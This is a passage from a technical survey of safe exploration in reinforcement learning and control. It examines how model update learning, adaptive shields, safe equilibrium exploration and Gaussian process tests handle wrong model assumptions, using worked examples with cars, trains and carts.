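Starting from 0 and starting from 1 are both safe under all three candidates. Starting from 1 separates all three, but starting from 0 only separates $F=5$ from the other two, because a value that starts at 0 stays there under both $F=0$ and $F=x$. If the truth is $F=0$, starting from 0 rules out $F=5$, and the rule for active experiments requires no more than that, but $F=x$ is then never ruled out.

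A program that counted how many models each action could rule out would have chosen action 1. In longer problems it would also have to plan ahead, since an action that rules out a model now may lead to a state where no further test is possible. The false model that remains doesn't compromise safety here, because the true model is also still in the set.

### A test that is never permitted

An action that would separate the models may also be unavailable because it is dangerous under one of them. Suppose a car drives in fog and must always be able to stop within 60 metres, and there are two models of its brakes. In the steady model, the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² at every speed. In the fading model, they do the same up to 22 m/s but have no effect above that speed.

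Under the steady model, the car can safely drive at up to about 24.5 m/s, where its stopping distance reaches 60 metres. Under the fading model, no speed above 22 m/s is safe, because a car going faster could never slow down. Braking for one second at 23 m/s would show which model is right, since the steady model predicts a speed of 18 m/s afterwards and the fading model predicts 23. But the car may not drive at 23 m/s while the fading model is in the set, and the two models make identical predictions at every permitted speed, so the car can never rule the fading model out. If the brakes are steady, the car stays safe but always has to drive more slowly than necessary.

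The algorithm could have tested a milder disagreement between the models. Suppose the fading model predicted braking of 2 m/s² above 22 m/s. A car at 23 m/s could then stop in just under 60 metres even under that model, so both models would permit the speed. Half a second of braking would slow the car to 22 m/s if the fading model were right and to 20.5 m/s if the other were, so the result would rule out one of them. The algorithm can therefore test predictions of small dangers but not of catastrophic ones.

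Designers may be content with that. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that a program updates while it learns the environment's transition probabilities. The paper argues against seeking a perfect estimate of every transition, especially those the policy rarely visits, because exploration carries risk. This makes sense for states the program has no reason to enter, but in the fog example the untested speeds would get the car to its destination sooner.

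### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested model update learning on a simulated car that had to follow another. An unknown factor $p$ multiplied the commanded acceleration $a$, so the relative speed of the two cars changed at the rate $p\cdot a$ instead of $a$. The simulation drew a new $p$ at random for each episode and kept it constant within the episode. Training ran for 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps each.

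Model update learning never crashed and earned considerably more reward than Justified Speculative Control, which crashed 204 times. This was a harder test of Justified Speculative Control than the earlier ones, because the errors in those had lasted only one step.

The comparison favoured the new algorithm in one respect, because its set of candidate models was designed to include the true one. Fulton and Platzer describe the experiments as validating their theorems for that case. The crash count shows how much it helps to have the true model among the candidates, but not how often engineers would manage to include it.

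### When every candidate is wrong

If the program deletes the last model and the measurements were accurate, the engineers know that their list was incomplete. The published algorithm doesn't act on this warning. It permits an action if every remaining model permits it, so when no models remain, it permits every action. The learner is then as unrestricted as it was under Justified Speculative Control. A programmer could add a line that stops the system or calls an engineer. Fulton and Platzer's earlier outline of the method, *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), suggests, as a last resort, looking for an unverified model that might still lead to reasonable behaviour.

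A false model that fits all the safe data triggers no warning. Suppose the car's brakes fail above 22 m/s, but the engineers never considered this. Their list contains the steady model and a weak model, in which the brakes deliver 4 m/s² at every speed. The weak model permits speeds up to 21.9 m/s, so it happens to keep the car out of danger while it remains on the list. Then the car brakes gently from 10 m/s. After one second it is travelling at 5 m/s, but the weak model predicted 6 m/s, so the program deletes it.

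The deletion is correct, but it removes the only restriction that was protecting the car, and the speed limit rises to 24.5 m/s. One model is left, just as there would be after a successful run. The first evidence against that model comes when the car brakes at 23 m/s and does not slow down.

The algorithm can also delete a model that later becomes the true one. On a dry road, it deletes the wet-road model, and it has no step that restores that model when rain begins. Fulton and Platzer describe a variant that restores the full set of models whenever the system switches tasks. They tried it on a simulated car that had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into a crosswalk. This helps if conditions change between tasks, but if rain starts during a task, the wet-road model isn't restored until the next one.

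### Ranges instead of a list

A finite list of candidate models can omit the true one even when the engineers have thought of the right kind of error. If the candidate values for braking deceleration are 3, 4 and 5 m/s² and the true value is 4.5, one accurate measurement contradicts all three.

Later methods keep a continuous range of possibilities and shrink it as data come in. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for transition probabilities. Its shield permits exactly the policies that are safe under every set of probabilities in the learned range. The paper proves that, under some assumptions, this keeps the learner safe in the true environment with high confidence, during and after training.

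*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to narrow down models of a machine's physics. Engineers write a model with unknown quantities and prove once that the controller is safe for any bounds on those quantities, as long as the actual values lie within the bounds. A program then tightens the bounds during operation, which lets the shield permit more actions.

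The main example is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The train can accelerate or brake, and the slope of the track adds an unknown acceleration $f(x)$ at position $x$, which is positive when the train is going downhill. The engineers assume that $f$ never exceeds $F$ and changes by at most $k$ per metre.

In one of the case studies, the brakes deliver 4 m/s², $F$ is 3 m/s² and $k$ is 0.0025. Before the shield has any measurements, only 1 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, so a train travelling at 30 m/s could need up to 450 metres to stop. Suppose the shield then learns that $f$ is at most 0.5 at the train's present position. The train will still stop within 450 metres, and over that distance $f$ can rise by at most 1.125. So the brakes will achieve at least $4-1.625=2.375$ m/s², and the train will need at most about 189 metres.

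The bound on $f$ comes from noisy readings. If the train measured $\omega_i$ at position $x_i$, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$

$$f(x)\ \le\ \sum_i\lambda_i\big(\omega_i+k|x-x_i|\big)+\sigma z_\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ are positive and add up to 1, and $z_\varepsilon$ is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging many readings reduces the noise term, but readings from further back add more to the slope term.

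Each such inference has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, and the program subtracts $\varepsilon$ from a *safety budget*, the total risk the user accepts. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving but the shield keeps working. By the safety theorem, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the initial budget.

The learner may decide when to use the budget and which readings to combine, but it must decide without seeing the readings' values. Otherwise it could take many readings of the same slope and keep only the most favourable one. For a similar reason, it can't reuse a reading in a later control cycle.

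### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the method in four simulations. In the first, a train went up and down the same hill repeatedly. In the second, a train had a new track in every episode, with either a precise sensor and rapidly changing slopes or a noisy sensor and nearly constant slopes. In the third, a robot with a lamp had to find a bridge across a river at night. In the fourth, an aircraft had to avoid another aircraft that might not be following the collision-avoidance rules.

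The table gives averages over three training runs. The shield with fixed bounds is the same shield without the updates. Neither shield allowed any crashes.

| Case study | Crashes in training without a shield | Final reward, no shield | Final reward, adaptive shield | Final reward, fixed bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 102.7 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
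| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 94.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot at the river | 325.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft | 987.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The best way to use the budget depended on the sensor. With the noisy sensor, $\sigma$ was 1 m/s² and the budget was $10^{-7}$ per episode, so a single reading leaves a margin of about 5.2 m/s². That is useless when $F$ is only 2.5, but averaging 100 readings reduces the margin to 0.52. With the precise sensor, a single reading leaves a margin of about 0.005, and using one from 100 metres back adds 0.2 because the slope may have changed, so it is best to use only the latest reading. The learner found a suitable strategy in both cases, although with the precise sensor it did slightly worse than a fixed rule that used new readings at every step.

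The robot learned to walk up to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. With fixed bounds, it never crossed the river. This case favours safe probing because the robot can see the bridge from the bank, whereas the car in the fog could find out whether a speed was dangerous only by driving at that speed.

A budget that sounds tolerable for one journey can be far too large for a whole training run. When Feng and colleagues raised the budget to 10% per episode, the train with the noisy sensor crashed 124 times during training. The guarantee still held, because training took at least 4,000 episodes and the budget therefore allowed an average of at least 400 crashes.

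### Readings that contradict the slope limit

The theorem applies only if the equations describe the machine correctly, the limits $F$ and $k$ are true, and the noise follows the stated distribution. In the train simulations, the researchers calculated both limits from the formula that generated the track, so they were guaranteed to be true.

Feng and colleagues argue that explicit limits like these are easier to interpret than a Gaussian process kernel, whose assumptions they call "nearly impossible to validate experimentally". For example, a railway engineer could compare $F$ and $k$ with a survey of the line.

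The train's readings could also refute the limits, but the shield does not use them for this. Suppose the noise never exceeds 0.3 m/s², and $k$ is 0.0025 as before. The train reads 0.5 at one position and 1.5 a hundred metres further on. The true values differ by at least 0.4, but the assumed limit allows a difference of only 0.25, so the limit is false. The first reading implies that $f$ is at most 0.8 at the first position and so at most 1.05 at the second. The second reading implies that $f$ is at most 1.8 at the second position. The shield keeps the tighter bound, 1.05, even though the second reading shows that the true value there is at least 1.2. SafeOpt had the same weakness when it intersected its confidence intervals.

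The shield also lacks a model monitor. Model update learning checks every transition against its equations, but here the program only estimates the unknown quantities the engineers named and uses the rest of the equations without checking them.

The aircraft study assumes that two pieces of evidence err independently, which would be harder to check in flight. A radio call and the other aircraft's trajectory can each indicate that it is following the rules, and each does so wrongly with probability $10^{-4}$. The budget is $10^{-7}$, so the shield relaxes only if both indicate this, which happens by mistake with probability $10^{-8}$ if the two errors are independent. If the same fault could cause both errors, the probability could be as high as $10^{-4}$, a thousand times the budget.

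## Where safe exploration stops: an analysis from 2026

The train's shield used an assumed limit on how fast the slope can change to make inferences about track it had not reached. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study how far exploration can go under this kind of assumption. In their analysis, a larger safe region provides more data to improve the model, and a more accurate model certifies a larger region as safe. Exploration ends when neither can improve the other.

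### Sets of possible next states

The *uncertain model* $\hat f$ in this analysis gives a set of possible next states for every state $x$ and action $u$, without probabilities. It is well-calibrated if the set always contains the true next state $f(x,u)$. The environment is deterministic and the measurements are exact, so a single trial shows what an action does in a given state.

A *feasible zone* $Z$ is a certified safe set made up of state–action pairs. Let $X_Z$ be the states that have at least one action in $Z$. Every state in $X_Z$ must satisfy the safety constraint, and every pair in the zone must meet the condition

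$$\hat f(x,u)\subseteq X_Z$$

Whichever state the system might reach next, it will have another permitted action there. The *maximum feasible zone* under a model is the union of all that model's feasible zones.

In a made-up example, a cart stands on a track whose positions are whole numbers, and it falls off beyond position 5. Its only action is to brake. The system has tried the brake at positions 0, 1 and 2, and each time the cart stayed where it was. Under the model, braking at any other position could move the cart back by one or forward by up to four. Braking at position 3 could therefore take it anywhere from 2 to 7. Since 6 and 7 are off the track, position 3 is outside the zone.

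### What has to happen before the zone can grow

Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed continuity for their Lyapunov method because they had to draw conclusions about unvisited states. Yang and colleagues derive a more exact requirement from their definitions. Let $Z$ be the maximum feasible zone under the current model. If an updated model certifies a larger zone, it must exclude a next state that the current model allowed for some state–action pair *outside* $Z$.

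To see why, suppose it excluded nothing there. Then the newly added pairs would lead only to states in the larger zone under the old model too, and the pairs in $Z$ would still lead only to states in $Z$. The larger zone would already have been feasible under the old model, so $Z$ could not have been the maximum.

A thousand more trials at positions 0 to 2 therefore won't help the cart unless something connects them to position 3. Yang and colleagues make the connection with a Lipschitz constant $L$, which here limits how far apart two next states can be relative to the distance between their state–action pairs. If $L$ is 1, the result at position 2 implies that braking at position 3, 4 or 5 takes the cart no further than that position, so all three enter the zone together.

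Yang and colleagues write that such an update is possible only if the environment has some form of continuity. Their proof shows the slightly weaker claim that the uncertainty outside the zone has to shrink, which other assumptions can also achieve. For example, with a finite list of candidate models, one gentle stop can rule out weak brakes at every speed without a Lipschitz constant. But the zone cannot grow without some assumption about places where the system has no data.

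### Pruning until nothing changes

The method, called *safe equilibrium exploration* (SEE), alternates between two steps. It first computes the maximum feasible zone under the current model, then tries everything in that zone and deletes as many possible next states from the model as it can.

Inside the zone, only the observed next state remains for each pair. Outside the zone, SEE deletes a next state if no function with Lipschitz constant $L$ could lead there and still fit the rest of the model. The result is the *least uncertain model* for that zone, and pruning it further would require another assumption.

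Finding every next state that could be deleted is hard, because it means searching for a complete set of transitions, one for each state–action pair, that are all compatible with one another. Yang and colleagues relate this to the clique problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Their practical algorithm uses a simpler check, deleting a next state if some other state–action pair has no next state compatible with it. This check misses some deletions, which can make the zone smaller but not less safe.

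Each round can only make the model less uncertain and the zone larger, so with finitely many states and actions the process must stop. It stops at an *equilibrium*, where the zone is the largest that the model certifies and the model is the least uncertain one for that zone. Some truly safe state-action pairs may still lie outside the zone.

The cart reaches such an equilibrium immediately if the engineers cautiously set $L$ to 2. Braking at 3 might then lead to 4, and braking at 4 might lead to 6, which is off the track. Position 4 fails, so position 3 fails too, and the cart never leaves positions 0 to 2 even though its brake works everywhere.

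Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, had already used Lipschitz constants to build sets of possible next states and expanded the safe set until nothing more could be added. Their robot must reach each trial through transitions it already knows, and it chooses the trial that should remove the most uncertainty per step. SEE assumes that the system can start in any state, which is easy in simulation but rarely possible with a real machine.

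In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) get a stronger coverage guarantee by instead assuming a known bound on the RKHS norm and a safe set to which the system can always return. They prove that, with high probability and up to a tolerance that depends on the noise, exploration eventually covers every safe policy connected to the already certified ones by a continuous path of safe policies. Safe policies without such a path stay undiscovered, because the system would have to run unsafe policies to find them.

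### Three simulated machines

Yang and colleagues first tested SEE on a double integrator, a simple model of a moving object. At each step, the chosen action is added to the object's velocity, and the velocity is added to its position. The object had to keep its position between −20 and 20 and its velocity between −15 and 15, using actions from −2 to 2. All values were whole numbers.

The researchers built the starting model by allowing every state in a disc of radius 2 around each true next state. They also gave SEE the exact next state for pairs close to the origin. The starting model was therefore certain to include the true next states, whereas engineers working with a real machine would have to find a model that does. The table shows the results for different values of $L$. Surplus next states are those that the model still allowed in addition to the true one.

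| Assumed $L$ | Rounds | Share of the truly feasible zone found | Surplus next states per pair outside that zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 (true value) | 8 | 100% | 5.6 |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% | 8.4 |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% | 12.0 |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% | 12.0 |

With the true constant, SEE found everything that was safe, but it couldn't predict exactly what would happen outside the safe set. This is a good outcome for a controller that never needs to leave that set.

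The collapse between 1.90 and 2.00 is striking because an engineer who guesses about 15% too high would get almost nothing. It is probably so sudden because of the grid. When two neighbouring pairs are one unit apart, next states two units apart become compatible exactly when $L$ reaches 2, as they did for the cart. The threshold might be different on a finer grid.

The starting knowledge had a similar threshold. SEE found 0.04% of the feasible zone when it was given the exact next state only for the state-action pair at the origin, 0.44% when it was given this for all pairs with states and actions within a distance of 1 from the origin, and 100% when the distance for states was 2. Making the rest of the model vaguer did much less harm. With discs of radius 10 instead of 2, SEE still found the whole zone, but took 11 rounds instead of 8.

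The second test used a pendulum with 21 angles, 21 speeds and seven torques. SEE stopped after 14 rounds, covering about 52% of the feasible zone. Yang and colleagues give two possible reasons but do not establish which applies. The true equilibrium may be smaller than the feasible zone, or the simplified pruning may have stopped short of the equilibrium. Increasing the radius of the discs from 3 to 4 reduced this coverage to about 10%.

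In the third test, a simulated unicycle moving at constant speed had to steer around an obstacle. The model was not exact in any region of this test, though the discs again contained the true next states. The first certified states were on the far side of the obstacle, heading away from it, and the zone grew backward from there. SEE found 95.78% of the feasible zone in ten rounds.

Yang and colleagues report no constraint violations in these experiments. But the starting model included the truth in every experiment, so the experiments test the pruning and expansion steps and not the assumption that both steps depend on.

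### A constant that is too low

If the constant is too low, pruning can delete the true next state. Suppose a patch of oil makes the cart slide from position 3 to position 6 when it brakes. The starting model is well-calibrated and includes every next position from 2 to 7. With $L$ set to 1, however, the result at position 2 leads SEE to delete positions 4 to 7, so the pruned model is no longer well-calibrated. Position 3 enters the zone, and the cart brakes there and falls off, even though every earlier trial had agreed with the assumed constant.

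Before that trial, the pruning could have revealed the error only if it left some pair with no possible next state. Suppose the engineers had known about the oil and allowed only positions 5 to 7 as outcomes of braking at 3. A constant of 1 would rule out all three, which would prove that the constant and the starting model can't both be right.

SEE has no instruction for this case. Under its definitions, a pair with an empty set of next states counts as safe, because the set contains nothing outside the zone. The practical pruning rule also deletes any next state that has no compatible partner at some other pair. Applied literally, this rule would empty every set outside the zone once a single set was empty, and every position on the track would then count as safe. A programmer could prevent this by stopping the system at the first empty set, which would also provide a useful alarm.

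A trial can also expose the error if the system survives it. Suppose the cart slides from 3 only as far as 4. This contradicts the pruned model, which allowed only 2 or 3. The results at positions 2 and 3 also show that the constant is wrong, because their next states are two units apart. SEE records 4 as the true next state and then prunes pairs outside the zone, without making either comparison. In this example, no set becomes empty.

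Even rounding can make a constant too low. The exact value for the double integrator is $\sqrt3$, about 1.732, which the paper rounds to 1.73. Two state-action pairs that differ by 1 in position, 2 in speed and 1 in action lead to next states about 4.243 apart, but a constant of 1.73 allows only 4.238. A program that used the rounded number could delete a true next state.

The pendulum's constants look much further off. According to the paper's equation, one extra unit of torque changes the speed by 0.9 radians per second, or 4.5 steps on the speed grid. Yang and colleagues assumed a limit of 2 for changes in the action alone and 3 overall. If the program measured torque in these units, both limits were too low, although the zone that SEE found still lay inside the true one. Higher limits would have left little to explore. Raising the action limit to 3 reduced the share found to 9.88%, and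 raising the overall limit to 4 reduced it to 8.55%.

### A wrong model that is pessimistic enough

Yang and colleagues point out that a model can leave out the true next state and still keep the system safe, as long as it errs on the pessimistic side. They measure the danger of a state–action pair by

$$G(x,u)=\gamma^{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the constraint is violated, assuming the best policy and the worst next states that the model allows. The number $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a violation two steps away gives a danger of 0.81, and a pair from which no violation can follow has a danger of 0. Safety survives if, for every pair,

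$$\max_{x'\in\hat f(x,u)}\ \min_{u'}G(x',u')\ \ge\ \min_{u'}G\big(f(x,u),u'\big)$$

The worst next state that the model predicts must be at least as dangerous as the real next state. (The paper's wording reverses the comparison, but its formula is right.) If the model predicts that the cart will land on 2 or 5 and it lands on 4, the mistake does no harm as long as 5 is at least as dangerous as 4.

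The system can check this condition only by trying the pair. For a newly certified pair, the left side is 0, so the condition requires the real next state to be inside the zone as well. If it isn't, the trial takes the system out of the zone. With oil at position 3, the condition held at positions 0, 1 and 2 and failed at position 3.

Pruning can also remove the pessimistic predictions that would have protected the system. The cart's starting model included position 7, which was even worse than the real outcome. The false constant ruled out both, because it rules out the next states furthest from those already observed.

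### Estimating the constant from data

When engineers don't know the constant, Yang and colleagues advise them to start with an overestimate and lower it until they get a reasonable solution, but never to go below the true value. The procedure doesn't show when the constant has fallen below that value. Lowering the constant can only enlarge the certified zone, even below the true value, so a dangerously low constant can look like a success.

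They also suggest estimating the constant from an existing data set, using a method from Wood and Zhang's *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function* (1996). A program draws random pairs of recorded transitions, calculates the slope between the transitions in each pair and keeps the steepest slope. It repeats this many times and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the results. The upper limit of this distribution is the estimate. It can exceed every slope in the data, but it still depends on where the data came from, and recordings from positions 0 to 2 contain no information about the oil at position 3.

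Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that data can't provide an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant unless they cover every input, because the constant is the steepest slope anywhere. Safe exploration needs an upper bound, but incomplete data can provide only a *lower* confidence bound, a value that the true constant exceeds with a stated probability.

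Another common estimate is the smallest constant consistent with the data. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) proves that an estimate of this kind approaches the true constant as data accumulate, but the proof covers only the limit. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) gives a result for finite data. By its formula, 300 random samples are enough for 95% confidence that at most 1% of further samples would exceed the estimate, provided the further samples come from the same distribution as the first 300. If that distribution covers only the certified zone, the result does not apply to the first step beyond it.

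Noise makes even refuting a constant less certain. In *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, Milanese and Novara (2004) show that the smallest slope limit consistent with the measurements depends on the assumed noise. For example, suppose the readings at two inputs 0.5 apart are 1 and 2. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, the slope limit must be at least 1.6, but if each can be wrong by up to 0.4, a limit of 0.4 is enough. An engineer who overestimates the noise may therefore keep a slope limit that the data would otherwise have refuted.

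## What the methods can and cannot test

Every trial had agreed with the cart's model until the cart slid off the track at position 3. More trials at positions 0 to 2 would not have revealed the oil at position 3, because it does not affect braking anywhere else. The other methods of safe exploration have the same problem, whatever model they use.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the true function is either $f$ or $g$. They are equal at every setting in a region $A$, and the measurement noise is the same for both. At a setting $z$ just outside $A$, $f$ is safe and $g$ is not.

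A method starts with the same information in both worlds, so it chooses its first trial in the same way. If that trial lies in $A$, the possible results have the same probabilities under $f$ as under $g$. The method therefore updates its model, computes its certified safe set and chooses its next trial in the same way too. Repeating this step shows that every possible record $H_n$ of $n$ trials in $A$ is equally likely in both worlds:

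$$P_f(H_n)=P_g(H_n)$$

Any alarm that a program computes from this record will therefore go off equally often in both worlds. If engineers design it to go off by mistake in at most 5% of runs when $f$ is true, it will detect $g$ in at most 5% of runs, however many trials the system makes in $A$.

The method is also equally likely to leave $A$ by trying $z$ whether $f$ or $g$ is true. That trial is a successful expansion if $f$ is true, but if $g$ is true it is an accident and the first evidence against $f$. A method that keeps the probability of this accident below $\delta$ must therefore keep the probability of the successful expansion below $\delta$. It can make successful expansion more likely only by assuming that $g$ is impossible, and no data from $A$ can test that assumption.

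The function that fell with slope $-3$ is an example. Up to 1.2, it gives the same scores as a function that stays at 1. SafeOpt assumed a slope limit of 1, so after measuring at 0 and 1 it certified everything up to 2.

Model update learning faces a version of this problem with a finite list of candidate models. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* reports that its experiments reduce the list to the true model, either alone or with others that the system cannot distinguish from it. The extra models can slow the system down but do not endanger it.

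### Errors that leave traces

The argument fails if $f$ and $g$ differ anywhere in $A$, and many modelling errors make them differ there. Brakes that are too weak at every speed are also too weak at 10 m/s on an empty road, and a pendulum that is heavier than the model assumes responds more slowly than predicted even when it is nearly upright. Safe probes can expose these errors because each involves a wrong *global parameter*, a number that affects the system's behaviour everywhere.

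The number of probes this takes depends on the noise. Suppose the two worlds predict results that differ by $\Delta$, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. To limit both false alarms and missed errors to 5%, the system needs about

$$n\approx 10.8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

trials. If one second of braking should slow a car by 5 m/s but slows it by only 4, and the speedometer has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, three trials are enough. If it slows the car by 4.9, the system needs about 270.

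An engineer who has ruled out weak brakes at 10 m/s may conclude that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² at every speed. The measurements support that figure at 10 m/s, but the assumption that it holds at every speed comes from the model. Brakes that fade above 22 m/s would have passed the same test.

The table compares the methods on this basis. In many rows, the published algorithm does not make the comparison that could refute the assumption, so an engineer would have to add it.

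| Method | Fixed assumptions | What a safe probe can refute | What it cannot refute | Response to refutation | Can the alarm come before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Kernel, norm bound, Lipschitz constant, noise bound | A bound that the safe scores already break | A bound that fails only beyond them | None | Yes, if steps are short and someone checks |
| LoSBO | Lipschitz constant, noise bound | Either bound, and the GP at no risk | A steeper drop beyond the last trial | None | Yes, if steps are short and someone checks |
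| Norm estimated from random functions | Kernel, distribution of the random functions | A distribution that keeps mispredicting results | Roughness outside the safe set | None | Only if the function is also rough inside |
| SAFE-BOCP | Safe initial settings, detectable violations | Neither, since it learns from violations | Safety of the initial settings in future | More caution after each violation | No, the violation is the alarm |
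| Lyapunov function with a GP | Calibration, Lipschitz constants, safe initial policy | Calibration at visited states | Continuity beyond visited states | None in the original algorithm | Yes, if the system is still in the certified set |
| Reachability with an in-flight check | Disturbance bound, GP prior | The bound at the current state | The bound further along the path | Safety controller takes over | Yes, if there is time and room to retreat |
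| Shield built from an abstraction | List of possible transitions | The list, if a missing transition occurs | Missing transitions that have not occurred | Permits every action | Yes, but the shield ignores it |
| Model monitor | Equations of motion | The equations in conditions already met | The equations in new conditions | ModelPlex uses a fail-safe action, JSC frees the learner | Yes, if enough distance is left |
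| Model update learning | True model is on the list | Candidates that mispredict a permitted action | Candidates that differ from the truth only in forbidden actions | Deletes the candidate; an empty list permits everything | Only if permitted actions reveal the error |
| Adaptive shield with proven bounds | Equations, slope limits, noise distribution | Slope limits that past readings break | Slope limits on the track ahead | None | Yes, if the slope breaks its limit early enough |
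| Safe equilibrium exploration | Initial sets of next states, Lipschitz constant | A constant that two trials break | Outcomes of untried actions | None | Only if the first surprise is survivable |

With a few lines of code, engineers could improve most of the responses to a refuted model, for example by stopping the system when two measurements break the slope limit. Such changes can't remove the gaps in what a safe probe tests, because those gaps follow from the argument about two worlds.

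### How long a step can be

A system can test a risky assumption more safely by taking shorter steps than the assumption allows. Suppose the score at setting $x$ is $m$ above the threshold $h$, and the true slope never exceeds $L^*$. At a setting $x'$ a distance $d$ away,

$$f(x')\ \ge\ f(x)-L^*d\ =\ h+m-L^*d$$

This is at least $h$ whenever

$$d\le\frac{m}{L^*}$$

Solving LoSBO's certificate for the distance gives the rule. If a reading $y$ can be wrong by up to $E$, the margin is $m=y-E-h$.

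Suppose an engineer believes that the slope never exceeds $L$ but isn't sure. The engineer can choose a higher limit $L^*$, keep every step within $m/L^*$, and compare the measured slopes with $L$ after each trial. If the real slope is between $L$ and $L^*$, the measurements can refute $L$ while the system is still safe.

The table applies this to the slope-3 example. The system starts at 0 and always takes the longest step that $L^*$ allows. The limit under test is 1.

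| Looser limit $L^*$ | Settings tried | Score when a slope first exceeds 1 | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra caution) | 0, 1, 2 | −1.4, unsafe | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.1, safe | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1.33 | 0.6, safe | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.46 | 0.21, safe | 3.0 |

With $L^*=2$, the system refutes the limit of 1 at $x=1.5$ and stays safe, but only by luck, since the true slope is 3. The measured slope of 1.8 is consistent with a limit of 2 because the step began on the flat part of the function. If the engineer now trusts the limit of 2, the margin of 0.1 allows a step of 0.05 to $x=1.55$, where the score is −0.05. The first evidence against the limit of 2 is an unsafe trial, just as it was for the limit of 1.

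A system can therefore safely test a tight assumption while relying on a looser one, but the looser one remains untested. Testing a limit of 4 would require steps based on a limit of 8 or 16. However many times the engineer repeats this, the loosest limit has to come from a source other than these tests.

Extra caution also requires more trials. With one parameter, raising the limit from 1 to 4 quadruples the number of trials needed to cross a flat region. With three parameters, covering a region in every direction takes roughly $4^3=64$ times as many.

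Noise sets a lower limit on the step as well. If readings can be wrong by up to $E$ and the true slope over the whole step is $s$, two readings are certain to refute $L$ only if

$$d>\frac{4E}{s-L}$$

For $E=0.05$, $s=3$ and $L=1$, the step must be longer than 0.1. With $L^*=4$, a step that long requires a margin of more than 0.4 above the threshold. Close to the edge of the safe region, where a test would be most useful, the permitted steps are too short for a single pair of readings to be conclusive.

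Fiedler and colleagues point out that LoSBO's proof still works if the slope limit is replaced by a limit of $\phi(d)$ on how much the function can fall over a distance $d$, where $\phi$ is any continuous, increasing function with $\phi(0)=0$. With $\phi(d)=2\sqrt d$, for example, the function may fall very steeply over short distances, and a margin of 1 allows a step of 0.25. This assumption covers more functions than a slope limit does, but the engineer still has to choose $\phi$.

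### Testing a Gaussian process with safe data

A GP also states how uncertain it is, and safe data can test that too. Before each trial, the model predicts a mean and a variance for the reading. After the trial, a program can calculate the standardized error:

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-\mu_{t-1}(x_t)}{\sqrt{\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)+\sigma^2}}$$

If the unknown function is a random draw from the GP and the noise has the stated variance, every $z_t$ follows a standard normal distribution, whatever the earlier results were. This holds even when the system uses those results to choose $x_t$, as safe exploration does. The sum of the squared $z_t$ after $n$ trials therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, and the test remains valid.

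With exact measurements, the sum equals $y^\top K^{-1}y$, which gave a lower bound on the squared RKHS norm. In the earlier example, with scores of 2 and 3.6, it was 15.1. A GP with that kernel would produce a value this large about once in 2,000 cases. This is strong evidence against the GP as a probability model, but the value is consistent with a squared-norm bound of 20.

The test is weak when there are few trials. In the same example, suppose the correlation between neighbouring settings is really 0.4 instead of the assumed 0.8. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detects this error about 20% of the time with one pair of neighbouring trials, and about 64% of the time with ten pairs far enough from each other to be independent. The experiments with real machines described earlier often had only 15 to 30 trials, and a small safe set may not have room for ten well-separated pairs. Running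 the test after every trial also creates more chances for a false alarm, so each test has to use a stricter threshold.

In *Kernel Model Validation*, Graziani and Ngom (2025) tested three kernels on data from a random function with a known kernel (Matérn, smoothness 1.5). They calculated the *Mahalanobis distance* for 80 held-out test points. This distance is the sum of squared errors after allowing for the correlations between predictions.

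| Kernel in the model | Mahalanobis distance (80 expected) | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 129 | 0.00043 |
| Matérn 2.5 | 85.8 | 0.307 |
| Matérn 1.5 (correct) | 80.7 | 0.456 |

The test clearly rejected the squared exponential kernel, but it did not detect that the Matérn 2.5 kernel was wrong, even with 80 points. Graziani and Ngom consider this acceptable, since every kernel is somewhat wrong and a model only has to be good enough for its purpose. A model is good enough for a safety certificate only if its lower bound holds at the next setting, and a P-value of 0.307 does not establish that.

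A single average can also hide errors that cancel. *Leveraging Locality and Robustness to Achieve Massively Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) calls a model "weakly calibrated" if its squared standardized errors average 1, and describes a better measure, which compares the percentiles of the model's predictions with the data. Suppose a model overestimates its errors in the middle of the safe set, where the squared standardized errors average 0.25, and underestimates them near the edge, where the average is 1.75. If half the trials come from each area, the overall average is 1 and the model passes. Yet its errors near the edge, where the safe set grows, are typically a third larger than predicted. An engineer could reduce this problem by testing the trials near the edge separately, but each test would then have less data.

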